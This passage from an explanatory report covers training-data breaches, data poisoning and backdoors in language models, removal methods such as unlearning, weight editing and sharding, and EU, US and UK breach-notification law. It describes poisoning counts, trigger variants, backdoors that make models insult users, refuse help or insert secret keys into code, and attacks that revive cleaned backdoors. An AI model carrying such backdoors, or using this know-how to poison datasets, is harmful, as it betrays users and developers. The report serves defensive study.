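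2. **Score the ease of identification.** The options are 0.25 (negligible), 0.5 (limited), 0.75 (significant) and 1 (maximum). Again, the highest score counts.
3. **Add the circumstances.** Loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity and loss of availability each add 0, 0.25 or 0.5. Malicious intent adds another 0.5.
4. **Read off the level.** A total below 2 is low, from 2 to just under 3 medium, from 3 to just under 4 high, and 4 or more very high. At the top level, people may suffer harm from which they never recover.
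5. **Add two flags where they apply.** One means that the breach affects more than 100 people, and the other that the data are unintelligible to the thief, for instance because of strong encryption with a key that is still safe.

The highest possible total is 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 6. In the scale for sensitive data, a reduction from 4 to 1 is misprinted as a reduction "by 1". ENISA's examples confirm that the score of 1 is correct.

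### A stolen set of contractor files

Suppose a thief copies a supplier's contractor files and sells them on a forum. Each file holds a name, a passport scan, a bank account number and a recorded interview.

On a literal reading, the passport and the name are simple data and score 1. ENISA gives a bare account number 2, so the data type scores 2. The files identify people directly, which scores 1. An unknown number of buyers adds 0.5, and malicious intent adds 0.5:

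2 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.0, or high

That seems too low. ENISA gives 4 to financial data that could enable fraud, and a passport, an account number and a video of the person's face could together help a thief pass an identity check. With a data type score of 4, the result is:

4 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.0, or very high

The method has no category for identity documents or biometric recordings, so the assessor has to make this adjustment deliberately. EU law now gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, which is another reason to choose 4.

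### A leaked set of pseudonymised chats

Now suppose the leaked data are chats with a medical chatbot, in which a random code replaces each user's name. The table that links codes to names is safe on another system. ENISA gives a data-type score of 4 to private messages that may reveal someone's health. The overall score then depends on what people wrote in their chats.

| What the chat reveals about its writer | Ease of identification | Stolen and sold | Left open by mistake |
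|---|---|---|---|
| Only a random code | 0.25 | 2.0, medium | 1.5, low |
| A few clues, such as a small town and a job | 0.5 | 3.0, high | 2.5, medium |
| An email address that appears elsewhere online | 0.75 | 4.0, very high | 3.5, high |
| A full name and date of birth | 1 | 5.0, very high | 4.5, very high |

The last column adds 0.5 because anyone on the internet could have read the chats, but nothing for malicious intent.

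A holder who looks only at the codes will report the first row. But under ENISA's rule the highest ease of identification counts, so one user who pasted in her own medical letter moves the whole dataset to the last row. That score is right for her but overstates how easily most of the others can be identified. Scoring each group separately and estimating its size is more useful.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 chats, each from a different user. Reviewers read a random 400 and find six that give a full name. That suggests about 750 such chats overall, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 300 to 1,600. If the reviewers had found none, there could still be about 370.

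The reviewers should also look for people mentioned in somebody else's chat. If a user asks about her brother's overdose and names him, the code hides her identity but leaves his name in the text. He needs his own score, which here is the maximum for both data type and ease of identification.

ENISA warns that its scores are not meant to indicate legal consequences, so a low score doesn't by itself justify keeping a breach quiet. The method also can't measure the harm from poisoned data, because its integrity score concerns people whose own records someone altered, and the patients a corrupted model misdiagnoses may not be in the dataset. That harm needs the separate estimate based on error rates.

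### How theft and poisoning help each other

A thief who already has the records can still gain from poisoning the dataset, because the next version will contain new people and the stolen copy shows how their records will look. The attacks of Al Mamun and colleagues and of Tramèr and colleagues depend on knowing the text around a secret, which even an old or partial copy of a dataset could supply.

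Stolen records can also help an attacker target a different organisation. Wen and colleagues' attack on base models requires a list of records whose presence in the training data the attacker wants to test, and a breach elsewhere could provide one. Stolen interview recordings could provide the two minutes of speech that Krčo and colleagues needed for a backdoor triggered by one person's voice.

Stolen filter settings may be less valuable than they look, since feedback from the filters did little for Graf and colleagues' poisoned comments.

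A breach also makes the remaining data less trustworthy. An intruder with write access for six days could easily add the few hundred documents that a simple backdoor needs. Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded data. It has not reported any changes to training data or publicly mentioned checking for them. A client that received data from Mercor after 24 March would have good reason to ask whether the data had been changed.

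| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tampered code leads to the theft of personal data | Happened at Mercor |
| Poisoned records make a model leak other people's records | Shown in experiments |
| Knowing the format of records makes such attacks work better | Shown in experiments |
| A thief uses stolen records to write better poison | Inferred, with no known case |
| A thief turns a stolen voice recording into a trigger | Inferred, though the backdoor itself worked in experiments |
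| An intruder uses a breach to poison a dataset | Inferred, though the Microsoft and DeepSeek exposures both gave write access |

### Questions for the first days

1. Which passwords and keys could the intruder have, and which of them still work? Cancelling them comes first, because the other answers keep changing while the intruder has access.
2. What could each stolen account read and write, and what do the logs record? Where nobody logged reading, the holder should assume that the intruder copied everything the account could open.
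3. Who is in the data, including relatives, referees, clients and anyone else named in free text?
4. Could anything in the data put someone in danger this week? The address of a woman hiding from a violent partner can't wait for a complete list of those affected.
5. Did anything change? The holder should stop training runs and deliveries, and compare the dataset with a signed version from before the intrusion. Records added since then have no earlier version to match, so somebody has to check them against their sources.
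6. Who received data, or a model trained on them, after the intrusion began?
7. What do the attackers claim, and do their samples match real records? A genuine sample proves that they have those records but not that they have everything they claim.

### Signs that the estimate is too low

A count of affected people that exactly equals the number of user accounts is suspicious, because it leaves out everyone those users mentioned. A start date that matches the day somebody noticed the intrusion is also suspicious. The right start date is the earliest day the intruder could have had access, which in the Microsoft case was almost three years before the discovery.

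The holder should also check whether its list of files covers the systems staff use for daily work. The samples that Lapsus$ published reportedly included Slack messages and internal support tickets, where employees may paste records they would never formally store there. If a published sample contains a kind of file that is missing from the list, the investigation has missed at least one system.

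The volume of stolen data can also help check the number of people affected. The attackers claim to have taken roughly three terabytes of interviews and identity documents from Mercor. By Nolan's rule of thumb, a terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video, so this would be at most about eight minutes of video for each of the 21,677 people on the official list, or four and a half minutes for each of 40,000. Both lengths are plausible, so the claimed size doesn't show which count is right. Mercor can do a better test, because its network records may show how much data left its systems. If that amount is far larger than the total size of the files on its list, the list is incomplete.

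A finding of "no evidence of misuse" is reassuring only if somebody has looked where misuse would appear. A bank may notice a fraudulent loan within weeks, but a contractor has no comparable way to find out that a stranger has trained a voice model on her recorded interview.

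## Removing poison or personal data from a trained model

Securing the dataset after an intrusion does not fix a model already trained on altered records. An audit may also find that a model leaks personal data even though nobody broke in. In either case, the owner has six options. The times and costs below are rough because they depend on the model's size.

| Option | Cost and speed | What it removes | How to tell whether it worked |
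|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Minutes, but users lose the service | Nothing, though it stops harm from copies the owner controls | Old links, apps and partners' copies no longer answer |
| Block certain outputs | Hours, plus a small cost for each reply | Only outputs that the filter recognises | Reworded and translated requests also fail |
| Fine-tune again | Hours to days | Some planted behaviour, unpredictably | The original attack and variants of it fail |
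| Prune or edit the weights | Minutes to days of expert work | Behaviour that depends on the changed weights | The attacks fail and ordinary answers stay the same |
| Apply unlearning | Up to a tenth of the original computing in the main test | Part of the influence of the listed records | The model behaves like one that never saw them |
| Retrain from a trusted version | The full cost of training | All influence of the records left out | The training log shows what the new run used |

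It makes sense to withdraw the model first and then choose among the slower options. A hospital that can't do without the model can go back to a release that predates the bad data.

### What deletion and filtering leave in place

Deleting a file from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, because the weights stay the same until somebody trains the model again.

An output filter doesn't change the model's weights. If it blocks a doctor's home address, the model may still give the address in another language or one word at a time. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities may be able to work out the address without the model producing it, as the loss-probing experiment of Al Mamun and colleagues showed for a secret number.

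*CleanGen* (2024) describes a more flexible kind of blocking for backdoors. When the model being used gives a token a suspiciously high probability, the method replaces that token with one from a second model. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, but the second model must not have the same backdoor. This can protect users while the owner prepares a lasting repair.

### The 2024 test of unlearning

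Unlearning changes a trained model, without fully retraining it, so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on film reviews.

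The researchers used four kinds of poison, which in most cases made up about 1.5–2.5% of the training data. One lowered overall accuracy, one made the classifier mislabel a chosen image, and one was a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney" in a review. The fourth was random noise, which did no harm but left a measurable trace.

No method removed all four kinds of poison. With 1,250 images of the first kind, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Training it further on the clean images raised this to 86.7%, not far below the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. But further training typically failed against the targeted poison and the noise. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training on the listed records, cut accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

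The researchers saved the random noise pattern they had added to each image. After unlearning, they calculated how the model's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel of the original image, and compared the result with the saved pattern. If unlearning had removed the pattern's influence, the match would average zero. In one example, the size of the match fell only from 0.346 to 0.234. Most of the methods appeared successful on a standard membership test, which uses only the loss.

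These traces were faint. Scores of that size correspond, under the researchers' formula, to a true-positive rate of about 2.4% before unlearning and 1.8% after, at a false-positive rate of 1%. So the test shows that removal was incomplete, but not that an attacker could learn much about any one record.

Further training on clean data often fails to remove poison, and experiments on simpler models suggest why. Poisoned records moved the weights further than ordinary records did, and in a direction almost at right angles to the changes that clean data cause. More training on clean data therefore does little to move the weights back.

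Both models in this study are small and old, but later work has not reversed its main finding. *MUBox* (2025) also tested unlearning methods that were given the full list of poisoned images, and found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as in its early stages, with basic problems in defining and evaluating unlearning. Organisations should be wary of any supplier that promises to make a chatbot unlearn one person's data.

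### Cleaning backdoored language models

Backdoor removal has improved since then, mostly when the defender knows something about the attack. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five methods on two models with 4 billion weights, each poisoned in six ways. Some backdoors made the model insult the user or refuse to help, and others made it insert a secret key into code. The table gives average attack success rates.

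| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW, which fine-tunes while keeping neighbouring layers' activations similar | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which compares clean and backdoored variants to find suspicious weights | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the trigger with proper answers | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
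| NEEDLE, the researchers' own method | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE edits the weights without further training. It averages the model's activations on prompts with the trigger and on the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction b, scaled to length 1. In its simplest form, the edit to a layer's output weights W is

W_new = W − b(bᵀW)

After this edit, the layer can no longer add anything to the activations along b. But b overlaps with the directions the model uses when refusing harmful requests. In one test, removing b alone raised the share of harmful replies by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore adjusts the edit to preserve four refusal directions, which cut the rise to about 6 points. It did worst on a backdoor that makes the model refuse, where up to 15.5% of attacks still worked.

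The averages combine very different results for different backdoors. After fine-tuning on prompts that contained the trigger, paired with proper answers, the insult and refusal backdoors succeeded at most 1% of the time, often a better result than NEEDLE's, but the code backdoors still succeeded 84–92% of the time. The training examples were general instructions, so the model probably never learned to ignore the trigger when writing code. CROW did well on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its score on ordinary tests.

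A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may still know what the attacker wanted. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with the same aim and a trigger they choose, then train the model to respond properly to that trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because both use the same internal mechanism to produce the harmful answer. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the method reduced the success rate of a backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style from 92.9% to 7.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on refusals reduced it only to 87.9%. The method worked much less well when the two backdoors had different aims.

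In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models with up to 8 billion weights. They planted eight backdoors, then trained each model to ignore one trigger. This took only 20 adjustments to the weights, using about 84 million tokens. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French, while the same amount of training on clean text removed neither. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. All the triggers were made of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

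The approach can fail outright on other kinds of model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried it on a model that retrieves documents for a search agent. The success rate of the defender's own backdoor fell from 100% to zero, but the attacker's backdoor persisted.

Other methods work without knowing the trigger or the attack's aim beforehand. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for tokens that act like a trigger, then disable the 0.1% of neurons most closely tied to them. They report that attack success fell by more than 95% in relative terms across six models, which kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. The search looks for tokens that make the model treat harmful requests as harmless, so it might miss a backdoor with another purpose. *Lethe* trains a clean model on less than a tenth of the data and merges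 its weights with the suspect model's. It also adds harmless background information to each prompt. Its best reduction in attack success was 98%, but any protection that comes from the added information is lost when somebody runs the model without it.

### Training in separate shards

A developer who expects to remove records later can divide the data into shards and train a separate sub-model on each, as Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The sub-models then vote, as in partition-and-vote training. To remove a record, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's sub-model. Until retraining finishes, the developer can leave that sub-model out of the vote, which ends the record's influence at once because no other sub-model was trained on it.

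With 20 equal shards, removing one record means retraining one twentieth of the system. If k records are scattered at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

| Records to remove | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 18.5 |
| 250 | 20 |

With 250 scattered records, the chance that even one shard contains none of them is about 1 in 18,500. Sharding therefore works well for occasional deletion requests but poorly for a poisoning attack of the size that worked for Souly and colleagues. Keeping all the records from one person or source in the same shard helps with both, since 250 comments from one account would then affect only one sub-model. It doesn't help if the attacker used 250 accounts that nobody can link.

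Sharding lowers accuracy and takes more computing, as partition-and-vote training does, so it suits smaller classifiers and fine-tuning better than pretraining. Retraining a shard also can't remove anything already in a shared base model.

### Checking that the removal worked

The best way to judge a cleaned model is to compare it with one that never trained on the poison or personal data. This shows what counts as success, because even a clean model sometimes gives a harmful answer or guesses a personal detail correctly. The owner should also put the clean model through the same cleaning, because otherwise they might blame the poison for damage done by the cleaning. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) did this with image classifiers and found that seven of eight cleaning methods lowered the clean model's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.7 percentage points, while the eighth ruined it. For a large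 language model, the owner may again have to use an earlier release instead.

Next, the owner should repeat the original attack with new prompts. Even if every attempt fails, the attack may still work occasionally. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts for each jailbreak test, and no successes in 99 tries would still be compatible with a true success rate of 3%.

Testing variants of a trigger matters as much as testing the original. In the pruning study, one trigger worked on 66% of harmful requests when it came first in the prompt and on 18% when it came last. Other words that the researchers made up also set off the backdoors. A useful set of variants changes the trigger's position, spelling and language, uses only part of it, and applies it to different tasks. The code backdoors that survived fine-tuning show why the tests need to cover different tasks.

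Some attacks search a cleaned model for remnants of its backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers an attacker who can only query the cleaned model and uses its answers to craft inputs that revive the old behaviour. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests how quickly a cleaned model relearns its backdoor. In some models, the attack regained a high success rate after only 50 new poisoned examples. The paper suggests that the backdoor's structure was still there, but its comparison didn't include a never-poisoned model, which might also learn the backdoor quickly.

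To test the removal of personal data directly, the owner can use the invented patients from a leakage audit, erasing half of them along with the real records. The model should then rank the erased patients' secret numbers no higher than those of invented patients who were never in the training data. Real records that appear in many copies may be harder to remove than the invented ones.

The owner should repeat the tests after any large deletion, even one that follows genuine requests. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poison along with records that cancel its effect, then asks the owner to delete the cancelling records. The model behaves normally until the owner complies. The attack works better when those records are removed completely, so the owner should also check the remaining records from the same contributor.

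### When only retraining will do

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld) states that retraining without a person's data fully removes its influence. Retraining fully removes the influence of poison only if the owner finds all of it. In the experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the effects even when the owner had identified 80% of the manipulated records. The poison left behind can still be enough. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents to create a simple backdoor and the owner finds 1,600, the remaining 400 are still more than the 250 that proved sufficient.

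Editing can sometimes do better than retraining in this situation. A method called SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the known poison, removed a simple image backdoor when the owner had found only 10% of the poisoned records. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. SSD was also among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success with one kind of poison doesn't extend to all kinds.

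An owner should retrain if any of these conditions holds:

- Somebody has to guarantee that certain records no longer influence the model, which some readings of the right to erasure require.
- There is strong evidence of tampering, but nobody knows the trigger or the attacker's aim.
- Even a rare failure would be serious, as with an agent that can make payments or open patients' files.
- The cleaned model fails any of the tests above.

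If the poison came from one source and the owner can't identify all of it, the new training run should leave out the whole source. Editing the model is more suitable when the trigger is known and its effect is limited, as long as somebody continues to monitor the model.

Retraining from a trusted version is possible only if the owner has kept:

- a signed version of the dataset from before the tampering, or a source for every record
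- the original base model, with a checksum from before the incident
- the exact training code, libraries and settings
- test cases that the attacker could not have changed, and the inputs that exposed the problem

Restarting from a copy of the model saved partway through training can reduce the amount of retraining, but only if the bad data appeared late in the run. When 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through a run, the first one appears on average after about 0.4% of the data, so almost every saved copy will have been trained on some of them.

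## Legal duties to the people affected

An owner who repairs a model may also have to report the incident, warn the people whose data leaked or changed, delete their records and pay compensation. In Europe most of these duties come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It covers organisations based in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

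The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that only stores or labels data on a controller's instructions is a processor. It has its own security duties and must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Articles 5 and 32 also require security that suits the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Article 32 mentions encryption, regular testing, and the ongoing integrity of the systems that process the data. A hospital whose annotators could relabel patients' X-rays unnoticed would struggle to show that it had protected integrity, even though neither article mentions poisoning.

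### Which incidents are breaches

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks.

| Incident | Personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| An intruder copies a dataset that contains personal data | Yes |
| An intruder changes a patient's label or notes | Yes, even if nothing left the building |
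| An outsider adds junk documents | Unsettled, but probably not if they arrived through a public web page |
| A poisoned model reveals somebody's training record | Unsettled, but probably yes |

Altering a patient's record is a breach, but the patient may never hear of it. If the intruder changed only the training copy, her doctors still have the correct record, so the risk to her may be too small to require telling her. The people at risk are future patients whose cases the corrupted model will get wrong. Article 34 gives them no right to be told, because it covers only the people whose data was breached.

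Junk documents are harder to classify. Suppose a stranger posts 250 gibberish comments on public blogs and a crawler collects them. Nobody's record has changed, nobody has seen anything private, and the stranger used the blogs as their owners intended. On a plain reading, this meets neither part of the definition. It seems strained to call it a breach on the grounds that adding to a dataset alters the whole and that Article 32 protects the integrity of whole systems, because the definition requires alteration of personal data and gibberish is not about anyone.

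The answer would be different in two cases. If the stranger broke into the storage system to add the documents, the intruder had access to personal data, and the holder should treat the incident as a breach unless it can rule that out from the logs. If the documents contain lies about a named doctor, they are themselves personal data, because false information about a person is still information about her. The holder then owes her a duty of accuracy even if there was no breach.

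When a poisoned model reveals a training record, somebody without authority has obtained personal data, which satisfies the second part of the definition. The first part, a breach of security, is harder to establish. The stronger argument seems to be that there was one, because preventing a model from disclosing its training records is a security task, and the attacker defeated that protection by tampering with the data. This argument is particularly strong if the developer knew about privacy poisoning and didn't test for it. A developer could argue that nobody broke into anything, since the attacker contributed records through an open form and then asked the chatbot questions like any other user. No ruling of the EU's Court of Justice appears to settle the point. The case for a breach is weaker for membership inference, where the attacker may have learned only that a person was probably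 in the data.

### Whom to tell, and when

The controller must record every breach internally. Under Article 33 it must also notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The notice should describe what happened, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences and the response. A controller that doesn't know all this yet can send an initial notice on time and add the rest later.

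European regulators treat a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller therefore has time to investigate an alarm briefly, but not to finish a months-long study of a model's behaviour when the logs already show that someone copied a dataset.

If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected in plain language and without undue delay, but sets no deadline in hours. The controller does not have to tell them if the data were unintelligible to the thief, for example because of strong encryption, or if later measures have removed the high risk. If telling each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller must instead make a public announcement or use an equally effective method.

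### When the model itself contains personal data

A stolen model may also be a breach if its weights contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, because its weights hold fragments and statistical relationships, not records. Five months later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so regulators must decide case by case whether a model contains any.

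The test has two conditions. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training data directly from the model, and very unlikely that anyone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, and the Board requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant" for every data subject.

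Privacy poisoning makes this much harder to prove. An average leakage rate is not enough proof, because an attacker can target one person. Tramèr and colleagues found in their experiments that poisoning raised the risk most for the records that had seemed safest, so testing only an unpoisoned model would mislead a developer.

Whether poisoning is a "reasonably likely" means depends on who could write to the data. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the cost and time an attacker would need, the available technology, and any outsiders who might get access to the model. A developer using a dataset built from public contributions could hardly leave poisoning out. If the dataset is a hospital's own notes, an inventory showing that only named staff could write to them would be good evidence that strangers could not have poisoned them. The inventory would not show whether a base model from a doubtful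 supplier had been poisoned.

The fictional clinic's audit result with decoys would defeat a claim of anonymity if outsiders could have added decoys. Even without decoys, the audit found one patient in 50 exposed, which would be difficult to call insignificant. Differential privacy with a small ε and the patient as the protected unit would better support a claim of anonymity.

If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to it as well as to the dataset. Publishing the model's weights then discloses personal data, and the theft of the weights is a personal data breach. The EDPB expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to assess whether the developer processed the data lawfully, for example by checking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed when the risk to people is greater.

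### Erasure

Under Article 17, people can have their data erased when, for example, the controller no longer needs it, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. Exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal claims, and some research that erasure would seriously impair. The controller must also tell recipients of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

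The right to erasure is fairly simple to apply to a stored dataset. It applies to a model only if the model contains the person's data, so the dispute again depends on the Board's test. If the model does contain the data, deleting the source file is not enough. The GDPR has no exception for models that are expensive to retrain, although a regulator must keep its orders proportionate. Under the Board's opinion, a regulator may, in a suitable case, order a developer to erase the whole dataset or the model.

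EU governments want to soften this for sensitive data, such as health records, that remain in a model by accident. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would have required developers to erase such data once they found them. If erasure meant re-engineering the model, developers could instead stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the governments kept the idea in the position they agreed in October. It would make output filters an accepted substitute for removal, although they leave the information in the model's weights.

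### Compensation for fear of misuse

Under Article 82, a person who suffers damage from an infringement, financial or not, can claim compensation from the controller or processor. It is less clear whether worrying that a thief will one day use the data counts as damage.

The leading case followed an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, after which personal data about millions of people appeared on the internet. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that fear of possible misuse of personal data can in itself be damage. The claimant must still prove the fear, and the national court must check that it is well founded in the claimant's circumstances.

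The judgment also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the controller bears the burden of proving that its measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability merely by pointing out that criminals caused the damage. Signed versions, access logs and test records are therefore evidence it can use in its defence, and a controller that kept none will have little evidence to give the court.

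A person may be unable to prove that anyone took her record, which will be common when the dataset is a web scrape. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 20 June 2024* (2024) held that fear of disclosure can be enough for compensation without proof that disclosure happened, provided the claimant proves the fear and its negative consequences. She must also prove an infringement and a causal link. In that case, tax advisers had mailed clients' papers to an old address, and nobody could establish what the new residents had seen.

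The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may better suit someone misdiagnosed by a poisoned model, since her own data may never have leaked. The directive treats software as a product, and a court can consider weak cybersecurity when deciding whether a product was defective. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of their training data and of pre-trained components such as base models. The duty also covers attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

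This duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The earlier date will normally apply to a credit-scoring model, and the later one to an AI system inside an X-ray machine. During the delay, the GDPR still requires organisations to secure the personal data in both, including patients' notes.

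The amending regulation may also help people who test for harm to particular groups. It extends the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Without such data, a tester often can't tell which group a model is failing.

The largest general-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per weight per token, so for the largest model of Souly and colleagues:

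6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²

That is about one five-hundredth of the threshold, so most hospitals and companies that train their own models are far below it. Even for developers above it, the security duty in Article 55 does not mention the training dataset. Neither Article 15(5) nor Article 55 requires anyone to tell the people in the data that something went wrong.

### The proposed change to breach notices

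A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR's rules on breaches. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. According to Cornelißen, the two main changes are that a controller would have to notify the regulator only if the breach was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

None of this is law yet. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that no right or obligation has changed. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. As of December 2026, the deadline is still 72 hours and the lower threshold still applies.

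The argument for the change is that regulators receive many reports of trivial breaches, such as an email sent to the wrong colleague. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU's data protection bodies support both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* notes that the extra day would not apply to notices to individuals.

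For training data, the higher threshold matters more than the extra 24 hours. At present, a regulator that receives a report can disagree with the holder's risk estimate and order the holder to tell the people affected. Under the proposal, a holder that judged the risk to be moderate would tell nobody outside the organisation. Holders of training data are especially likely to underestimate the risk, because they may check only the pseudonyms and miss the names in the text.

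The Council's position would also relax the rules on pseudonymised data. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them. If a company bought pseudonymised chats and they were then stolen, it could conclude that it had no breach to report, even though the thief might identify some of the writers from what they wrote.

### The United States

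The United States has no general federal law on breach notices. Every state has its own law, and most apply when a breach exposes certain listed types of data. California's list includes a person's name together with an unencrypted Social Security number, passport number, medical information or certain biometric data. A login with its password also counts.

A list is easier to apply than an estimate of risk, but it works poorly for training data. A chat that describes its writer's divorce, job and street might identify her to a neighbour, yet it contains nothing on the list. California also requires that someone acquired the data without authorization, so altering a record or adding junk documents is not a breach unless the intruder also took data. If a poisoned model revealed a named person's Social Security number, that might count as a breach, though this appears untested.

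Since January 2026, businesses have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the Californians affected, with extra time if police ask for it or if the business needs it to work out what happened. Unlike Europeans, Californians can claim roughly $100 to $800 each from larger businesses without proving any loss if poor security lets somebody steal listed data.

The federal HIPAA rules protect health records only when they are held by healthcare providers, insurers or companies that work for them. These organisations must presume that an unauthorised use or disclosure is a breach unless they can show a low probability that it compromised the information. They have at most 60 days to tell patients about a breach. The definition of a breach doesn't mention altering information, though a separate security rule requires these organisations to protect the information's integrity. None of these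 rules cover notes that meet the federal standard for de-identification.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than European regulators in ordering companies to delete models. In 2021 it accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement over WW International's weight-loss app for children included a similar requirement.

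Such an order removes everything a model learned from the data, without anyone having to settle whether the weights contain personal data. But the companies in these cases had misused or wrongly obtained data, which is different from having lawfully collected data stolen. The orders also came from settlements, so they set no binding precedent. An individual can complain to the FTC but has no right to such an order.

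### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, still under the title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It has the same definition of a breach and the same 72-hour deadline. The EU's omnibus will not change the UK version, so a company with users in both places may eventually have to work with two thresholds and two deadlines.

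The Information Commissioner's guidance describes a breach as a security incident that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data. This definition clearly covers altered records, but the same doubt remains about whether it covers junk documents. According to the guidance on AI, some models contain personal data, and if someone asks for that data to be erased, the developer may have to retrain or delete the model.

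### One breach on two continents

Suppose a company in Dublin trains a dictation model on recordings and account details from 8,000 people in the EU and 3,000 in California. As a contractor for an American hospital, it also holds dictated notes about 2,000 patients. At 10 a.m. on Monday 2 November 2026, the company confirms from its logs that an intruder has copied all of this data.

| When | What has to happen |
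|---|---|
| Monday 2 November | The company cuts off the intruder and tells the hospital |
| Thursday 5 November, 10:00 | The first report reaches the Irish regulator, with details to follow |
| Without undue delay, here Monday 9 November | People in the EU who face a high risk receive a message |
| Wednesday 2 December | Last day to notify Californians whose listed data are gone, unless an extension applies |
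| 15 days after those notices | California's attorney general receives a copy, because more than 500 residents are affected |
| Friday 1 January 2027 | Last day for the hospital to write to its patients and notify the federal health department |

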